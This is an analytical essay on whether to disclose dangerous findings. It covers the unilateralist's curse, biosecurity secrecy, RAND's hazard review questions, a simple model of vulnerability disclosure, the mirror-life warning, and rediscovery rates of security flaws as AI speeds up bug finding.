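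The chance that at least one of *N* people wrongly publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is each person's chance of doing so. Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from a simple model in which each person estimates the value of publishing, with a random error, and publishes if the estimate is positive. If the true harm equals one standard deviation of that error, *p* is about 16%, and with four people a mistaken publication is about as likely as not. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased on average. Auctions have the same problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

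The 40% figure applies when the scientists' errors are independent. If they all trained under the same professor or relied on the same mistaken paper, they would tend to be wrong together. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance of publication would be 5%, the same as for one scientist. For most real groups it would be between 5% and 40%.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could lead to an immensely powerful explosion. He correctly guessed that other scientists were doing similar experiments. At first he vowed to tell no one. After war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which, by Bostrom and colleagues' account, started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat didn't publish anything, so his case also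 shows that telling people privately can be as hard to undo as publishing a paper.

Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the group acts no more often than it should. Discussing the evidence together would help, but with an information hazard the discussion itself spreads the information. Each person can instead imagine being the most optimistic of the group, with everyone else having decided against publishing, and ask whether publication still looks worthwhile. They can also hold a vote, or imagine one, and follow the result even if they privately disagree. An arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would work too, because the group would then face only one person's chance of error. In 1974, molecular biologists acted as a group when they suspended some genetic engineering experiments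 until a conference at Asilomar, California, could agree on safety guidelines.

Asking a senior colleague is an easier version of the same remedy. If each of the ten scientists had to convince a second person, who was equally reliable and whose errors were independent, the chance of a mistaken publication would fall from about 40% to about 2.5%. This is probably the best argument for the habit, and it holds even if the senior colleague is no wiser than the scientist.

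The curse matters more in some fields than in others. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but notes that many institutions already catch individual mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on to the next stage, even though rivals may have rejected it, because years of testing will follow. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious where such protection is missing, as it can be when disasters are rare, regulation is weak or technologies are new. One of his examples is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

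In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether the synthesis of horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist may go ahead even if 99 out of 100 leave such work alone. Expert 9 in the 80,000 Hours interviews also studied this case, but concluded that the threat from synthesising such viruses needed more publicity, because governments could reduce it and were paying too little attention.

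### When staying silent is the mistake

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies when any one person can block an action. If ten reviewers must all approve a useful warning, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, the warning has about a 40% chance of never appearing. A National Academies report describes something close to this. James Diggans, a biosecurity specialist, said that reviewers' opinions of what was hazardous varied widely with their tolerance for risk. The least tolerant could have an outsized influence, because information was removed from a publication until every reviewer was satisfied.

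A lone discoverer has even more power to block a warning, because nobody else knows there is a decision to make. If ten people know and each judges independently, a mistaken silence is less likely to last. But if they all follow the same rule or consult the same senior colleague, they may all stay silent by mistake. Asking one trusted person therefore reduces the risk of reckless publication but gives that person's errors more influence.

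In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. But withholding the sequence also limited how many laboratories could work on one. When other laboratories received samples, their tests contradicted the original findings, including the claim about antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues conclude that wider disclosure might have done more good than harm, because secrecy made it harder to find out how serious the threat was.

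Lewis and colleagues compare the toxin case with a more frightening one. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to control mouse populations reported that an altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, which raised fears that someone could alter smallpox in a similar way. Critics said that publication could only endanger people. Defenders replied that other scientists might otherwise create something similar without realising the danger, and the paper did prompt work on smallpox drugs. Lewis and colleagues don't settle the argument, but they think disclosure needed a stronger justification here than for the toxin, because a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, while the toxin might have become a terrorist's weapon.

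*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects more broadly that Harriet Tubman and other people who defied the prevailing view did a great deal of good, and that society already has many ways to discourage such people. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar difficulty. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, would presumably have voted against Daniel Ellsberg's decision to leak them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures, and that a fairer vote might have included outsiders. They also concede that if a group's members are already too reluctant to act alone, their principle will make the problem worse.

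This concession matters in biosecurity because some groups are biased toward publishing and others toward silence. A laboratory competing with a rival has strong reasons to publish, so more restraint would probably help. Newcomers in a reading group, who already defer to senior people, may be too ready to stay quiet. Bakerlee and Alexanian would reply that newcomers can seldom do much good with the information.

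A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggests that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally." When people form their own views before consulting each other, their errors are more independent, so their eventual agreement is more informative. But people will find it difficult to form an independent view of a threat if nobody will describe it to them.

### Criticisms of the silence

Newcomers to biosecurity can't easily learn what is too dangerous to share, because the most instructive examples are secret. Crawford and colleagues complain that calling "Info hazard!" ends discussions, and that nobody can explain why because the explanation might be hazardous too. When Expert 3 entered the field, it was surprisingly hard even to define the problem to work on. Senior people also disagree about what is too dangerous to share, so watching them doesn't help newcomers much. Some newcomers react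 by avoiding the whole subject, or by choosing one of the few projects that everyone considers safe.

Bakerlee and Alexanian largely accept this criticism. When an imagined critic says that such norms are awful for clear thinking, they reply "Agreed, it's awful", and add that even the best possible compromise would probably be frustrating. They try to limit the damage by listing subjects that experienced colleagues consider generally safe to discuss, including past weapons programmes and several controversial papers. For some subjects, such as the DNA companies, they also say what would go too far. Newcomers can learn from the list, but it helps least with new ideas, which are the hardest to judge.

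Secrecy also makes it difficult to debate priorities. An adviser might want governments to stockpile powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people. At $500 each, the respirators would cost $40 billion, not counting storage and replacement every few years. A finance minister would ask what kind of pathogen would make cheaper masks inadequate. If secrecy keeps the adviser from answering in detail, the minister has to take much of the case on trust.

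Bakerlee and Alexanian say they have been able to set their own priorities mostly from published research and the history of weapons programmes, and that speculative details are rarely decisive. This is convincing for measures such as disease surveillance, which natural epidemics and laboratory accidents would justify anyway. It is less convincing for an expensive defence against something worse than any past epidemic, because the decision may depend on details that an adviser won't discuss.

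AI research has a similar problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who test whether AI helps people develop biological weapons, or who publish the results, may risk breaking security laws or treaties. They often test AI on harmless substitute tasks instead, and much of the other relevant data is classified. How much AI adds to the risk of biological weapons remains very uncertain.

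Secrecy gives power to the people who hold the secrets. Expert 7 says that a small number of people have gained a great deal of influence in biosecurity by using concern about information hazards. This expert likes most of them but doesn't trust their reasoning when outsiders can't check it, having seen them make too many mistakes on subjects where outsiders can. Expert 7 still keeps their secrets, because being cooperative and trustworthy matters in a field like this.

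Funding makes the problem worse. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for much of this community's work, and critics inside the community say that its unusually cautious staff have become gatekeepers. Newcomers may consult an experienced person who later decides whether they get a grant. Bakerlee and Alexanian seem aware of this, since they mention that Alexanian, one of the people readers can ask for advice, is not a grantmaker in the field. Gatekeepers could fairly reply that someone has to judge these cases and that experience helps, but outsiders can't tell how much it helps without access to the cases.

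Other critics think insiders may protect risky research. An independent hacker can embarrass a software company and still have a career, but many biosecurity specialists work in or alongside the universities that do the dangerous experiments, which makes them more like the company's own security department. A specialist who criticised those experiments too openly could lose the contacts needed to influence them. Armstrong's account of the flu research supports part of this argument, because it describes researchers who, when challenged by outsiders, tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities were close to their own.

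Open conversation has also stopped at least one risky plan. Crawford and colleagues describe how, in the early 1970s, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory mentioned a planned genetic experiment to other students. A scientist named Pollack heard about it and warned Berg of a danger that the laboratory had not fully considered. Berg later helped lead the moratorium that preceded Asilomar.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that withholding a method doesn't require anyone to hide who is doing an experiment, who approved it or how safe the laboratory is. That distinction is sound, but people can easily blur it by calling anything awkward an information hazard. Expert 8, who takes information hazards seriously, says that officials often keep quiet about suspected weapons programmes because they will need to work with the countries concerned, rather than because the information is hazardous.

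Secrecy can even keep information from the people responsible for defence. Companies that make DNA to order have to decide which orders are dangerous. According to Expert 5, the government gives them only some of the sequences it is worried about, so a company may fill an order without knowing that the government considers it a threat. Expert 5 calls this probably the strongest argument against treating information as a hazard. Expert 2, who works in government, says academics similarly have no good way to pass a dangerous finding to officials who could act on it.

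Of the 11 experts, numbers 3, 5, 7 and 9 mainly want more openness, while 8, 10 and 11 put more weight on caution. 80,000 Hours did not choose them as a representative sample, so the count is weak evidence about the field as a whole. None of the 11 argues for publishing instructions. They disagree mostly about whether to discuss general ideas and how many people need to know the details.

### RAND's questions for organisations

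Atanda and colleagues try to replace some of this private judgement with a written procedure. Their framework for RAND's biosecurity centre has 26 questions, 10 in one form and 16 in another.

Project leaders fill in the shorter form along with their research proposal, and the form usually takes less than half an hour. The first question is whether the project is likely to discover a new kind of information hazard, create a new instance of a known one or make an existing one worse. If the answer is no and managers agree, the project moves on quickly. Otherwise the researchers describe the information, the harm it could do, who might use it and how they would reduce the risk. They must also list the benefits, including any non-security benefits that the world would lose if they abandoned the work or withheld the results.

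Researchers then complete the longer form within eight weeks of the project's start, and no later than its midpoint, because some hazards become clear only once work is under way. They score several questions about likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5, but may answer "I don't know" to some of the questions about consequences, such as how well anyone could detect misuse. They complete both forms again before publication, in case the project has produced something unexpected.

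The average scores for likelihood and consequences place the project on a five-by-five grid, which leads to one of four recommendations. RAND can proceed without restrictions, publish the results without hazardous parts such as methods and sensitive data, or do the research but share the results only with selected people who need them. In the most serious cases, it should not do the research at all. For example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences would go ahead, but RAND would leave the methods and sensitive data out of the publication.

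The grid is least reliable for unlikely disasters. Atanda and colleagues warn that it puts probabilities of 0.01% and 1% in the same category. For an event that would kill a million people, those probabilities mean 100 and 10,000 expected deaths. They recommend especially careful judgement in these cases, which worry the biosecurity community most. The grid also measures only risk, so managers have to weigh the benefits separately.

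Even so, the procedure addresses several of the criticisms. Researchers have to give reasons and consider the downsides of secrecy, and managers can convene a review board that includes outside experts. Atanda and colleagues also suggest that institutions publish anonymised summaries of past cases to give newcomers some of the examples they lack.

Researchers can also publish their reasons for disclosing a finding alongside it, so that readers can judge those reasons for themselves. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models can help people with little biological training match or exceed experts on some computer-based biology tasks. The researchers acknowledge that publishing this result could draw attention to a dangerous possibility, but argue that concealing it would make it harder to develop access controls and other safeguards.

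RAND's procedure does less to address the concentration of power. Managers decide when to convene the review board and can overrule it. Open Philanthropy partly funded the project, although RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. The procedure also doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse, because it governs only one organisation. If ten organisations make the same discovery and each reviews it separately, the most optimistic can still publish.

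## What changes when a threat has no fix

If one of those ten organisations does publish, the harm depends largely on how soon somebody can repair the weakness. A simple model with invented figures illustrates this.

### An illustrative model

Suppose someone finds a vulnerability and considers the next *T* years. While the finding stays secret, attackers who discover it independently carry out an average of *a* attacks a year. Once it is public, attackers carry out *p* attacks a year. A fix arrives after *L* years and stops the attacks.

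In this example, *a* is 0.1 attacks a year, or one a decade, and *p* is 0.5, or one every two years. The fix takes three months, so *L* is 0.25 years, and *T* is five years. The table shows the expected number of attacks for each choice. It also covers a vendor that ignores private reports but fixes flaws within three months of publication, and a threat that nobody can fix.

| Choice | Formula | Fix in three months | Vendor acts only after publication | No fix |
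|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | *a* × *T* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Report privately | *a* × *L* | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Publish at once | *p* × *L* | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2.5 |

When a flaw can be fixed quickly, reporting it privately prevents 95% of the attacks that would happen if the finder said nothing. Even publishing it immediately is better than saying nothing, because three months of high risk are less dangerous than five years of low risk.

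With no fix, *L* equals *T*. A private report then achieves nothing, and publication is worse than silence whenever *p* is greater than *a*. If a fix does eventually arrive, publication is better than silence as long as the fix comes within *a* × *T* ÷ *p* years, which is one year with these figures.

Supporters of full disclosure thought they were dealing with the vendor in the middle column. If a vendor is merely slow, publication is better than a private report only if it speeds up the fix by a factor of more than *p* ÷ *a*, which is five. The factor of about two and a half that Arora, Krishnan and colleagues estimated would not be enough. A deadline hurries the vendor without raising the attack rate above *a*.

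The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. It treats all attacks as equally severe, although publication may attract amateurs who do less damage than the experts who would have found the flaw anyway. It also leaves out deterrence, which could even make *p* lower than *a* if publicity convinces attackers that defenders are watching or that the attack is harder than it sounds. It omits what defenders learn from publication, such as how to avoid the same mistake in their next product. And it holds *a* constant, though AI is making flaws easier to find.

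Slow installation also adds to the expected total. Suppose the discoverer publishes the details when the patch comes out, and a tenth of customers take another year to install it. If attacks fall in proportion to the number of exposed customers, these late installers add 0.1 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.05. That triples the total for a private report from 0.025 to 0.075, and most of the attacks come after the patch, as they did with the worms that Culp complained about in 2001.

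### What decides who benefits

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework helps estimate these quantities for a real finding. It covers only security, so a publication that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worthwhile if it benefits science, prosperity or public oversight of research.

Some attackers would learn of the finding even if it were not published, either by discovering it themselves or by hearing it from other attackers. If most would soon learn of it anyway, *p* is not much higher than *a*, and withholding the finding has little benefit.

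Researchers often justify publishing a dangerous result by saying that a rival group is about to publish it, or that most of it is already in print. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, five laboratories with the same result could each publish it because the other four were about to. This is good advice if the field can agree on restraint and keep to it. But if a rival is certain to publish next week, waiting protects nobody, except perhaps by helping to establish a norm of restraint.

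Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some will never see the paper or won't understand it. The paper may contain everything an attacker needs, or only one part of a project that also requires money, equipment and skill. Even purely defensive research can help attackers, since the design of a detection system may show how to evade it.

Publication therefore does little for the least capable attackers, who can't use it, or the most capable, who don't need it. It mainly helps those in between, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The limits of that zone depend on what the researchers release. Ready-made attack code can help people with almost no expertise, while an insight that only a handful of scientists could have had will help even highly skilled attackers. A trained AI model is especially useful to people who can't afford to train their own.

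A warning is less valuable if defenders already know about the danger. It is more valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses than when there is one obvious way to misuse it. Its value also depends on how many people start looking for a solution, and on whether the weakness is superficial or built into the system's foundations. If nobody can remove the weakness, detecting attacks may be enough to stop or deter them, though some attacks would overwhelm any defence. The owner of a website can protect every user by changing its code in one place, but a solution that needs thousands of people to change their equipment or habits takes much longer. In the model, these considerations determine *L*.

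Shevlane and Dafoe's clearest example of knowledge with no matching defence is nuclear engineering. If scientists had published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, countries such as India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities, but not much better able to protect their own. Basic facts about the size of the explosion and the danger of fallout would help people protect themselves, so some nuclear information is still worth publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe also note that a country with nuclear weapons may deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, an effect that the simple model leaves out.

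### Why software is a poor template for AI research

Shevlane and Dafoe applied the framework to AI because several research teams had borrowed their case for openness from computer security. One team, at the University of Washington, built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published the code. The team argued that malicious people could easily build their own version, that defenders needed to study the attack, and that secrecy offered no real security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, made a similar comparison with computer security when his team released a text generator.

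These arguments often work for software, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubted they would work as well for AI. AI can do things that normally require a person, such as talking on the phone, writing comments or trading shares, so its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social arrangements rather than errors in code. These arrangements are slow and hard to change, and many of them are useful. People can learn to distrust what they read, but they will then also distrust some true information.

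Shevlane and Dafoe also didn't expect automatic detection to solve the problem. Grover's developers found that fake articles that got past their detector were harder to catch unless it could train on many new examples. A system for spotting artificial voices might have to monitor everyone's phone calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices.

It was also unclear whether defenders would learn more than attackers. A state running a disinformation campaign might employ people who could build a text generator themselves, but many less capable groups could not. Far more people can rebuild a system from a paper than could have come up with the idea. Some of the main defenders are companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and might well have made the discovery on their own.

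This is a good reason not to assume that publishing AI research improves security. But the evidence is a few examples and an argument about what AI misuse has in common, so it can't show how often publication does harm. The paper also dates from January 2020 and is mainly about research that gives people new abilities, so it applies less to a jailbreak that a model's maker can still fix.

### Master keys and the slow repair

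People who say a threat has no fix may mean that no adequate repair or defence exists, as with a nuclear bomb, or that a repair exists but takes years or decades to reach everyone. They may also mean a threat that does not exist yet, where the best protection is to warn the people who might create it. The case for secrecy is much weaker when people could act on a warning, even slowly.

Blaze's master-key weakness is an example of a flaw that is slow to repair. Anyone with the key to a single lock could make the master key for the whole system. According to Blaze's fact sheet, *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003), this took little skill and left no evidence.

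After finishing the research in autumn 2002, Blaze quietly sent the details to people in the lock trade, the police and the security field. By January 2003, he had some evidence that criminals were circulating them too, and he concluded that a public warning would do more good than harm. The New York Times ran the story, Schwartz's *Master Key Copying Revealed* (2003), on the front page of its business section. Blaze had started with something like coordinated disclosure, but no vendor could send a patch to locks already in people's doors.

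In his essay *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), Blaze describes several days of angry letters from locksmiths. Most said both that everyone already knew about the weakness and that it was too dangerous to publish. He found this inconsistent, but both could be true if "everyone" meant locksmiths. Robert Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, wrote to a security mailing list that the techniques were more than a century old and that the trade's own courses taught them. Some burglars and students also knew them. Customers were the least likely to know, so they had the most to learn from publication. But the news also reached many people who had a key to an office or flat and had never thought of misusing it.

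Blaze had heard that the industry had known about the weakness for more than 50 years without warning its customers. In that time, lock designs that resisted the attack had failed in the market because buyers did not know why they needed them. Although publication could not repair the old locks, it could lead people to buy resistant ones in the future. It also gave building managers a reason to take cheaper precautions, such as keeping individual keys in a locked cabinet or using separate master keys for different departments.

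In this model, whether to publish depends heavily on how many years are considered. With the earlier figures and a five-year horizon, publishing is better than silence only if the repair takes less than a year, and replacing the locks in most buildings would take longer. With a 50-year horizon, the repair can take up to ten years. A trade that looks only a few years ahead can decide against publishing every time and still be selling the same locks 50 years later.

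The locksmiths had a better argument than the one Blaze mocked. In a mailing-list discussion of the news, Len Sassaman (2003) reported a common view in physical security that users are not the best judges of the threats they face. He also questioned whether people who don't need high-security locks should have to buy them. Many small offices could sensibly accept the risk. A tenant who learned about the weakness usually couldn't change the building's locks, though the landlord could.

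A longer private warning might have helped if manufacturers had used it to promote safer designs. Blaze had little reason to expect that, given their record, and the details were already spreading. He was probably right to publish, but it is hard to be sure without knowing how many people tried the attack afterwards and how many buildings changed their locks.

### Mirror life and the threat nobody has built

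Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of its main building blocks. Mirror life would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made it, but in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) say scientists might be able to in the next 10 to 30 years.

Immune systems largely recognise bacteria by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade them. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not work against them either. Mirror bacteria could then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water. In *Microbial Primer*, Cooper and Sweere (2026) conclude that neither containment nor medical countermeasures could reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Even secure laboratories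 have accidents, and someone could deliberately remove any safeguards built into the bacteria. Drugs might help some patients, but once the bacteria were established in the environment, removing them would be practically impossible.

Once such an organism was released, there would be no fix. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report, even though the biosecurity habits described in the previous section would seem to favour silence. Zimmer (2024) reported in The New York Times that they called for a ban on research that could lead to such an organism.

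They explained their decision in *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They accepted that publishing would draw attention to a potentially destructive development, and did not think publishing was always the best way to deal with a threat. But without a warning, well-meaning scientists might create mirror bacteria, unaware of the danger. Creating them within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, which a malicious group would struggle to manage alone. The warning would therefore give such a group little practical help, and it would make respectable scientists and funders much less likely to do most of the work for it.

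Scientists warned in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, but this public warning did not stop funders from supporting work on mirror cells decades later. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a team that hoped to design, build and safely deploy them. Chinese and European funders supported related work. According to the essay *Biological risk from the mirror world*, the geneticist George Church initially said in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect people, but he later signed the 2024 warning.

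The model needs a change to cover this case, because it assumes all the danger comes from attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that their framework could also apply to people who cause harm unintentionally, and such people may stop if warned. Suppose, again only for illustration, that well-meaning research carries a 9% chance of causing a disaster and deliberate misuse a 1% chance. If a warning cuts the first risk to 1% and doubles the second to 2%, the total falls from about 10% to 3%. If the original risks were instead 1% from research and 9% from misuse, the same proportional changes would raise the total from about 10% to about 18%. So even when no fix exists, whether to publish depends on whether the disaster is more likely to come from well-meaning researchers or from attackers.

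The scientists also consulted widely before deciding. James Smith, one of the 38, told 80,000 Hours that leading immunologists, ecologists and biosecurity experts had looked for a flaw in the analysis that would rule out a catastrophe, and had not found one. The group included people who had wanted to make mirror life. They could still have shared a mistake, but the decision clearly did not rest on one optimist's judgment.

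Scientists responded quickly. In a 2025 article for Think Global Health, two of the scientists behind the warning said that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a conference at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in signing a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Several US funders said they would not fund such work. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before anyone could create mirror life.

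Binding rules have been slower to arrive. There was still no moratorium in February 2026, when the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told the writer Ireland that he was disappointed. Fady thought it should be easy to agree not to do research that leads directly to mirror life. It is harder to decide what to do about research that brings mirror life closer but has other uses. For example, individual mirror molecules could make longer-lasting medicines. A government roundtable in January 2025, summarised in the UK Government Office for Science's *Mirror life*, stressed the difference between such molecules and anything that can reproduce itself. In July 2026, Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* still described prevention as harder than people might think.

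Publication also let outsiders challenge the science. One commenter on *Biological risk from the mirror world* gave a less than 1% chance that a mirror bacterium would be meaningfully more dangerous than the ordinary version, because antibodies can recognise many unnatural substances. Others replied that the immune system might never receive the signal to produce antibodies. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) note in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that the immune system can respond to some mirror-image molecules, but they doubt that these responses would be enough.

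Imperiale and Casadevall, two founding members of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, judge risky experiments by three criteria. The research should address a problem humanity must solve to protect itself, suitable experts should have weighed its benefits and risks, and researchers should be able to minimise the dangers. They conclude that research on mirror molecules largely meets these criteria but research on mirror organisms does not, partly because there may be safer ways to make the same useful products. They are reassured that this debate began before anyone had done a dangerous experiment, whereas the debate over making bird flu more transmissible began only after scientists had done it.

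Researchers can also test parts of the argument safely, using mirror molecules that cannot reproduce. Fady's organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has proposed experiments on whether immune systems would recognise mirror bacteria. Secrecy would have made such tests much harder, as it did with the botulinum toxin.

The warning has done less to address deliberate misuse. Smith now worries most about malicious people, and also about AI making mirror life easier to create. Malicious people will still be able to read the warning when the technology arrives, so the warning's long-term value depends partly on whether governments restrict the work before then. The early results are encouraging, but they come from a period when nobody could have built a mirror bacterium anyway.

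It also helped that scientists had little to lose by stopping. Smith expects mirror life to have only minor benefits and to attract no strong commercial interest, and contrasts it with AI and nuclear technology, whose potential benefits are enormous. An AI company is likely to resist a warning much more if heeding it means giving up a profitable capability.

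## How long a dangerous finding stays secret

A programmer who keeps a flaw secret for 90 days and a biologist who never mentions a threat both assume that nobody else will find it soon. Security researchers call a second, independent discovery "rediscovery". If an attacker rediscovers the flaw during the programmer's embargo, they may break into customers' systems before the customers are warned. The biologist's silence can also do harm, because it delays people who could have been working on a defence.

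Spy agencies sometimes keep a flaw secret so they can use it, and the United States has a formal process for deciding when to do this and when to tell the vendor. The decision depends partly on how likely someone else is to find the flaw and use it against Americans. There was little good data on that likelihood until 2017.

### Two estimates from 2017

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected records of 2,679 vulnerabilities, almost all of them serious, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. A second party had also reported 340 of them, or 12.7%, before they became public. This rediscovery rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

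An earlier version of the paper gave a higher figure, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported as 15% to 20% within a year. For that version, the researchers relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database. They later learned that Google's automated testing system had filed many of the duplicates, and that in other cases one person had reported the same flaw twice. They rechecked the records by hand and published lower figures in October 2017.

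The 12.7% is not quite a yearly rate, because the count for each flaw stops when the flaw becomes public and people have little reason to report it again. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, partly because the vendors fixed flaws quickly. The method also misses some rediscoveries. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other. It is a standard example of rediscovery, but the 12.7% excludes it because OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher.

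Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND reached a much lower figure in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). According to CyberScoop, they analysed a rare collection of more than 200 zero-days, vulnerabilities unknown to the people who would have to fix them. According to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, the collection ran from 2002 to 2016, Ablon and Bogart did not say who had supplied it, and over half of the vulnerabilities were still unknown to the public.

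Someone else had found and disclosed less than 1% of a given stock of these zero-days after 90 days, and about 5.7% after a year. Vulnerabilities stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half years, according to the RAND findings that the blogger Patrick Durusau reprinted.

Herr and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the two estimates to differences in data and method. Their records cover popular products that many people search for flaws, often for a bounty. RAND studied flaws that somebody had kept for use, which were probably harder to find. A second private report counts as a rediscovery in the vendors' records, whereas RAND counted only public disclosures by someone else, so its figures would miss a rival spy agency that found the same flaw and kept it secret. Neither method detects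 criminals who find a flaw and tell nobody, though these are the cases that someone setting an embargo most needs to know about.

Even an accurate rediscovery rate would not settle whether to keep a flaw secret. In slides for *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a Black Hat session with Herr and colleagues, Ablon gave two possible explanations for a low rate. Vulnerabilities may be hard to find, in which case keeping one secret is fairly safe. Or they may be so plentiful that two people rarely find the same one, in which case fixing one protects users only modestly because attackers can use another. Ablon also gave the opposing argument that any chance of rediscovery may be too great a risk.

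Both explanations depend on how thoroughly people search. Suppose ten groups examine the same program and each finds a random 5% of its flaws. If an eleventh group finds a flaw, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten has found it too. If better tools let each group find 20%, the chance rises to 89%. The real overlap is probably larger, because groups tend to find the easy flaws first. AI improves each group's search and lets more groups take part, and both effects suggest that the 2017 estimates are now too low.

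### A quiet fix in Linux

In his second essay, *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, Kaufman describes a secret that lasted only days. Around the start of May 2026, a Linux vulnerability called Copy Fail became public. Hyunwoo Kim realised that the fixes were insufficient and shared a further patch the same day. Kim followed the usual procedure for Linux networking code, which was to explain the danger to a closed list of security engineers and fix the code in public without mentioning the danger there. The engineers had agreed to an embargo of a few days, but someone else noticed the change, understood what it meant for security and said so publicly. This ended the embargo, and the full details were released.

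This practice comes from an attitude Kaufman calls "bugs are bugs". Attackers might be able to exploit any mistake in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so its developers fix every mistake quickly, without singling out the dangerous ones. There are so many changes that outsiders often don't notice which ones fix dangerous mistakes, and this leaves time to update machines.

Kaufman admits that this never worked perfectly, but he thinks AI makes the problem much worse. AI can read every change as it appears, and this is getting cheaper. A larger share of the changes are also security fixes now, so a search finds more of them. Kaufman showed Kim's fix to three AI models, and all three identified it as a security patch. When he showed them only the altered code, one classified it as definitely a security patch, one as probably a security patch, and one as probably not. He ran each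 test once and did not try any harmless changes for comparison. The results show that AI can recognise a quiet fix, but they don't show how many false alarms someone would have to check when screening thousands of changes.

A longer embargo, such as the conventional 90 days, would not have kept the flaw secret either. Another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, independently reported it nine hours after Kim did, so at least two parties would have known about it on the first day.

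The essay does not say whether Chen, or the person who exposed the fix, used AI. Copy Fail had also just drawn attention to Linux, so several people may have been looking in the same place at once. The episode is therefore better evidence that a secret can be short-lived than that AI helped expose it. It also suggests that an embargo is most likely to fail just after someone publishes a similar flaw, because other researchers are then looking for more.

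Kaufman says he does not know how to resolve the problem, but he tentatively favours very short embargoes that get shorter over time. A long embargo can make a flaw seem less urgent than it is, and it prevents most people who could help from working on the repair. AI also speeds up defenders, so an embargo once too short to be useful may now be long enough to write a patch. This argument is reasonable for Linux, where Kim had a patch ready on the first day, but weaker for products that take months to update.

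### A firmware flaw found twice

Most hardware makers build their firmware, the software that runs first when a computer switches on, from open-source code called EDK II. For 18 years this code contained a flaw that could let someone on the network take control of a machine before its operating system loaded. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a system built on its Gemini models. In early September an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic also found it, from the code alone. The EDK II project published an advisory on 22 October and rated the flaw's severity 9.5 out of 10.

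AI made both discoveries, so this case is better evidence of AI's effect than the Linux episode. The flaw had survived since April 2008, and then two companies found it within about four months. A flaw's age used to be some reassurance that it was hard to find, but AI has weakened that reassurance too. Anthropic says that one of its models found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

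Still, one example can't show how often two companies find the same flaw. People heard about this coincidence because it was striking, and a flaw that only one company finds attracts less attention. Both companies were also leading AI developers with access to powerful models, and attackers with weaker tools might have taken much longer to find the flaw.

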